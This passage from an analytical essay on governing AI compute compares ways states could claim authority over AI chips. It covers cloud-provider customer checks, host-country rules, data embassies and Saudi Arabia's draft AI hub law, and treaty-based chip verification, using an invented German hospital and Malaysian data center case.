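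Courts elsewhere can refuse to treat the servers' location as decisive. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi over the training of ChatGPT, and OpenAI objected that its servers were abroad, citing the Getty case. The Delhi High Court rejected that objection on July 24, 2026. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court considered storage on American servers only the last step in a process that began with access to ANI's material in India and included answers to Indian users, and that the court warned that companies could otherwise evade Indian law by moving that step abroad.

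ANI still did not get an immediate order against OpenAI. The judge provisionally found that the training fell within India's exception for research, according to Mint's *Can Indian publishers sue OpenAI over ChatGPT training*. OpenAI has appealed the finding that Indian law applies, arguing that the training claim concerns acts "entirely outside the territory of India", and the court scheduled a hearing for December 5 (Business Today's *OpenAI says Indian copyright law cannot govern overseas AI training*).

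A developer can avoid the AI Act by keeping its model off the EU market, but not by moving its chips. Meta took a similar step in 2024, before the Act's duties for models applied. Its license for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta had earlier said it would withhold such models because European regulation was unpredictable. The cost of leaving a market of about 450 million people probably deters most large developers, but a small one with few European customers may find it cheaper to stay out.

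## Proposals on which state should govern AI chips

Developers follow the AI Act because they want European customers. Few countries have a market large enough to make a developer change its model, and even fewer have a leading developer to regulate at home. Four proposals would instead base a state's authority on the chips or on the companies that run them.

| Proposal | Which state would act | Legal ground | What it would need to know |
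|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies check their customers | The operator's home state | Nationality abroad, territory at home | Who the customers are and how much computing they use |
| The host country regulates | The state where the chips are | Territory | Which chips are there, who rents them and for what |
| The host lets foreign law apply | The "guest" state whose law applies | The host's consent, in a treaty or statute | Whose data and systems are on the protected site |
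| States declare and verify their chips | Every state that joins | A treaty | How many chips each member has, where they are and what they do |

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments oversee the most advanced developers partly through the companies that supply their compute. Banks already do similar work when they identify customers and stop illegal payments, as do airlines when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding. Cloud companies would have four roles:

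- **Securer:** The company protects its buildings, networks and servers so that nobody can steal a developer's weights, algorithms or data.
- **Record keeper:** It keeps general information about its customers and how much computing they use. It would usually hold these records itself until a law or warrant required it to share them, but regulators could demand automatic reports on very large training runs.
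- **Verifier:** It actively checks who a customer is and whether certain facts about the customer's work are true, such as whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
- **Enforcer:** It limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules, for example by refusing to run a model that lacks a required license.

A cloud company can do much of this without reading its customers' data. For billing, it already records the type and number of chips each customer uses, and for how long. Power use and network traffic also give clues about the kind of work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even honest customers could cause many false alarms. If a company ran 1,000 large jobs,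 of which 20 were training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

Measuring the amount of computing is easier. At the speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second assumed in earlier examples, a chip would take about 2.8 million hours to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company could add up a customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approached that number. But if the customer split the work equally among four companies, each would see only about 700,000 chip-hours. Ansari considers coordination between companies the main difficulty in checking customers.

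A cloud company cannot yet tell what data a developer used, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let developers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

The operator's home state would enforce these duties, so the United States would gain the most power, because American companies run most of the cloud regions outside China. Cloud access is also easier to adjust than chip sales. The scheme fails if a developer moves to an operator whose government has no such rules. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to developers that use their own data centers, but a company that checks its own laboratory has a conflict of interest.

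In the invented hospital case, the United States would act because the operator is American. Heim and colleagues exclude services that only offer access to a finished model, so the hospital's summaries would not trigger any checks. The Chinese company rents chips and trains on them, so the operator would have to identify it, measure how much computing it used and stop the training run if it broke a rule. The operator could do this without reading the patients' notes. If the Chinese company moved to a nearby Malaysian operator, the United States would no longer have an American operator keeping records of the company's use, and could exert pressure only through the supply of chips.

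### The fate of the 2024 customer-checking rule

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included know-your-customer (KYC) duties for cloud companies, similar to the identity checks that banks perform. BIS proposed a rule to carry them out on January 29, 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it had three main parts:

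1. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers.
2. The Commerce Department could restrict or forbid access for certain foreign people or countries.
3. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Lu explains in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that a report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses (which identify internet connections). But the proposal did not explain how a cloud company could tell what a model would be able to do. The company might have had to examine the customer's training data, which is much more intrusive than counting chip-hours.

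The public could comment on the proposal until April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the proposal also relied on an order from Trump's first term, so its identity checks may still have a legal basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* records that the government has not enacted the rule, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation", so the government seems to have neither adopted nor formally withdrawn it.

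In November 2026, BIS revived customer checks through export law. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers of American cloud services from any foreign country, including those using chips inside the United States. The new rule covers only chips abroad and customers linked to China and other listed countries, but it also applies to data centers run by foreign companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers restricted American parts in foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the product. Neither the proposal nor the rule covers American customers. Heim and colleagues would also check American customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model.

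### Regulation by the host country

A host country has authority over its territory, so it can regulate chips there even if foreigners own, operate and use them. It doesn't need a domestic developer or a large market to do so. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that it could require an audit before a training run starts or decide which systems may run on local chips.

Host countries could also ask for a share of the computing power. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that many developing countries fear being left behind, and that a United Nations advisory body has called for "federated access" to compute. For example, a government could grant a data center's building permit only if the operator reserves 2% of its chips for local universities.

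A host government gains bargaining power once a data center is built. Before construction, the cloud company can choose another country. Afterward, it cannot move the building and power supply on which it has spent billions of dollars, so the government can impose stricter terms. But the company must replace its chips every few years and can put the next generation elsewhere. Customers can leave even sooner, because they only have to move their data and software.

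To regulate training, the host would need to know who rents the chips and how much they use. Malaysia's planned disclosures of GPU imports and electricity use would not provide this information. The government could require operators to keep the customer records that Heim and colleagues describe and to give regulators access to them. It would also need staff who could understand the records and notice gaps.

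Suppose Malaysia required a license for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company would pass that threshold after about 12 days on 10,000 chips. If it did half the work in Indonesia, neither country's records would show more than 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Malaysia could copy the AI Act and count computing done anywhere, but it would have to trust the company to report the Indonesian half. The company could also move the whole run to Indonesia. Southeast Asian governments would have more success with the same rule and shared records, though they compete for the same investment.

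If Malaysia's monitoring law let inspectors read whatever was in the chips' memory, the German hospital would have to account for that power in its transfer assessment. A host country that wants European customers therefore has a reason to limit its inspectors to usage records.

### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's draft law

A host country can also give up some of its authority. Estonia began looking for a safe place abroad for government data after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to Euronews (2019). It chose a server room in Luxembourg, so that public services could continue if someone destroyed the main servers at home. Under an agreement the two countries signed in June 2017, Luxembourg leases the premises to Estonia in full working order and gives Estonian representatives access. The premises are "inviolable", like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without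 Estonia's permission.

This is usually called a "data embassy", but e-Estonia (2020), the Estonian government's information service, says it is not an embassy in the traditional sense and is something "completely new under international law". Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* notes that Monaco, at about two square kilometers, is too small to protect its data from a natural disaster by storing a copy elsewhere on its own territory.

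Both sites serve a single government that wants to protect its own data. Saudi Arabia proposed something much broader in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would allow foreign law to apply to all or part of a commercial data center. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three types:

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Which rules would apply |
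|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, which would have the site to itself | Immunities and privileges set out in a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A foreign operator, whose compliance a foreign government guarantees | The foreign country's law, also under a treaty |
| Virtual | A service provider and its customers | For customers' content, the law and courts of a country where the customer has its home or is incorporated |

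Saudi Arabia could still intervene in a virtual hub if it reasonably believed that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state. Its Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement if diplomatic relations broke down, or in order to protect national security or sovereignty. The law's protections would then continue for at least 120 days so that users could move out. That might be long enough to copy files, but probably not to find 10,000 replacement chips while demand exceeds supply. The protection would therefore be weakest when a foreign user most needed it, during a serious dispute between the two governments.

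Public consultation on the draft ended on May 14, 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not enacted it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, discussed digital embassies at a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), published in May, sets out a framework for such sites. Jovan Kurbalija, who leads the diplomacy organization Diplo, objects to the word "embassy" and suggests alternatives such as "diplomatic enclave", according to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* (2026). The word could matter in law because people may expect a hall of rented chips to have all the protections of a diplomatic mission.

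These arrangements could also leave chips with little effective regulation. If Saudi inspectors could not enter a site, the guest state would have to supervise a data center thousands of kilometers away. A company might look for a guest state with lenient laws, much as shipowners register ships in countries with few rules. The virtual hub limits this choice by requiring a link to the customer's own country, but a company could create a subsidiary in a lenient country and make it the customer.

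Suppose the US company moved the German hospital's work from Malaysia to a virtual hub it operated in Saudi Arabia. The hospital would be the customer, so the company could choose German law and courts. If the company instead rented chips from a Saudi operator, the operator might treat the US company as its customer and choose American law.

Even if German law applied, sending the notes would still be a transfer under the GDPR, and Section 393 would forbid it unless Saudi Arabia had an adequacy decision. The draft would give German authorities exclusive jurisdiction over the content, but this would bind only Saudi Arabia. A US court could still use the CLOUD Act to order the American operator to hand over any notes it held.

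### International agreements to declare and verify chips

Governments could also agree to limit certain training runs and let each other check compliance. Bernabei and colleagues discuss an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. The new agency's inspectors would get their authority from the consent of member states, so they could enter a data center regardless of its operator's nationality.

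Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China, for example, could verify such an agreement. They use a limit on the size of training runs as a test case. The process would have three main steps:

1. **Locate the chips.** Each state declares its AI chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory, because a secret data center is harder to find than a sale by one of a few manufacturers.
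2. **Set aside sites that cannot break the limit.** Some have the wrong kind of chips or too few of them. This step becomes less reliable if developers can train one model across many small sites.
3. **Check the remaining sites.** Each keeps a record of its chips' work and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 could supply about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the limit. Ten such sites working together could therefore exceed it.

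Inspectors could verify a record by repeating part of the work in a data center that both sides trust. Building one would be hard because each side would fear that the other might steal its models. Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. They can send text answers to users but cannot exchange results with other groups quickly enough to join a large training run.

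Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even in the near term, if governments allow enough physical access. But most of the technical methods still need years of work, and Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least developed. For example, chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and harder to monitor.

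*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they concentrate on monitoring known sites and give less attention to controlling new chips and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is also the first task to become impractical as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days.

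Other records can help, but they have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold about 3.4 million. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the data centers Epoch had identified housed only 15% of all these chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies could probably find many more.

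These papers are more useful on the technical questions than on the legal ones. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support and do not cover how to punish violations or share benefits. Heim and colleagues call for international adoption of their cloud scheme but leave its legal details to later research. Ansari lists sovereignty among the threats to hardware-based governance. Bernabei and colleagues deal more directly with politics. They expect countries building their own AI industries, such as France, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, to resist a US-led system.

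Negotiations could also take too long. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from then until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, three more years to negotiate the IAEA's statute, and another year before it took effect. An equally slow process for AI would produce a treaty in the late 2030s.

As the hospital case shows, an agreement would have to settle early which state declares chips in Malaysia that an American company operates and a Chinese company uses. If each member declared only the chips on its soil, and the United States and China joined but Malaysia did not, nobody would declare these chips. If members also declared chips that their companies operated abroad, the United States would declare them, but Malaysia could still refuse to admit inspectors. Covering both location and operator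 would leave fewer gaps, though members would need a shared register to avoid counting chips twice.

Inspectors who repeated a sample of the data center's work might need the hospital's patient notes, and sharing those notes could require another legal ground under the GDPR. Restricting the connections between chips would be safer for the hospital, because inspectors would not have to see any notes and summarizing them needs little outside communication.

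### Privacy, power and conflicting laws

The strength of privacy objections depends largely on what governments want to know. Lu distinguishes usage records, such as the number of chips and the length of a training run, from customers' content. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but American courts have often given less protection to information that people share with a company. Lu therefore expects weak protection for usage records and much stronger protection for encrypted content. A cloud company that searched content only because the government required it might count as a government agent, and its search would have to meet constitutional standards.

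Lu also argues that forcing cloud companies to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably violate the First Amendment, because courts can treat computer code as speech. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the legal question remained open.

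Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of large companies, and that laws such as the GDPR protect individuals much more than companies. This argument is persuasive for chip-hours and payment records, but weaker for prompts and training data, which can contain information about millions of people who have no contract with the cloud company.

Critics also fear that controls on compute would give too much power to the United States and a few companies. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission objected that Biden's executive order would contribute to "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. The intermediary scheme would also make some companies police their competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, a competitor, so it would have good reason to want an independent authority to decide whether Google could disconnect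 it.

Supporters can answer that American companies already have this power and that public rules could limit how they use it. Foreign customers could also switch providers, and Heim and colleagues accept that oversight might make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, including to governments. But customers can switch only if another operator has enough chips, and few do. Host-country rules and international agreements would spread authority more widely, although the United States could still influence both by controlling chip exports.

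Giving more states authority over the same chips increases the risk of conflict between them. Malaysia might forbid operators to give customer records to foreign governments while the United States demanded those records from an American operator. The operator would then have to break one country's law, much as a cloud company can face conflicting duties under the CLOUD Act and the GDPR. The two governments could avoid some conflicts by agreeing to let the operator confirm that a customer had exceeded a threshold without handing over the customer's files. They would still disagree if one wanted to stop a training run that the other allowed.

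### Legal authority and outdated thresholds

American customer checks have had a weak legal basis. A new president revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it appeared, and lawyers dispute whether BIS has authority for every part of the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale notes that the outgoing Congress described the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, as an expansion of BIS's authority. A statute would settle much of that dispute and be harder for the next president to reverse.

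Thresholds based on computing power become outdated quickly. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which amounts to sixteenfold growth in two years. A threshold that covered only the largest training run in the first year would soon cover many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing. A regulator might therefore want to raise the threshold to spare ordinary developers, but also lower it to catch dangerous models.

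The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold, but the Act gives no formula for changing it. One group of researchers cited by Ansari recommends raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it regularly. Regulators could also use computing only to decide which models to examine, then base stricter duties on the capabilities found in testing. The Act already allows something similar when a provider argues that its model does not pose the expected risks.

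Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards that address many of these objections:

1. Exclude small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI.
2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify action before any harm occurs.
4. Review regularly which technologies the controls cover.
5. Set limits on what officials may do and fair procedures for how they do it.

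The first safeguard would exclude nearly all chips. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. But excluding small users conflicts with searching for hidden clusters, since inspectors may have to check whether small sites are part of a large training run.

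In the hospital case, the second safeguard would keep officials away from the patients' notes, and the third would give them no reason to control the summaries. The Chinese company's training run might justify controls if it were large enough. The fifth safeguard would then require the authorities to tell the company which rule it had broken and let it challenge the decision before an independent body. To bring a challenge, the company would first need to know whether that body was in Malaysia or the United States.
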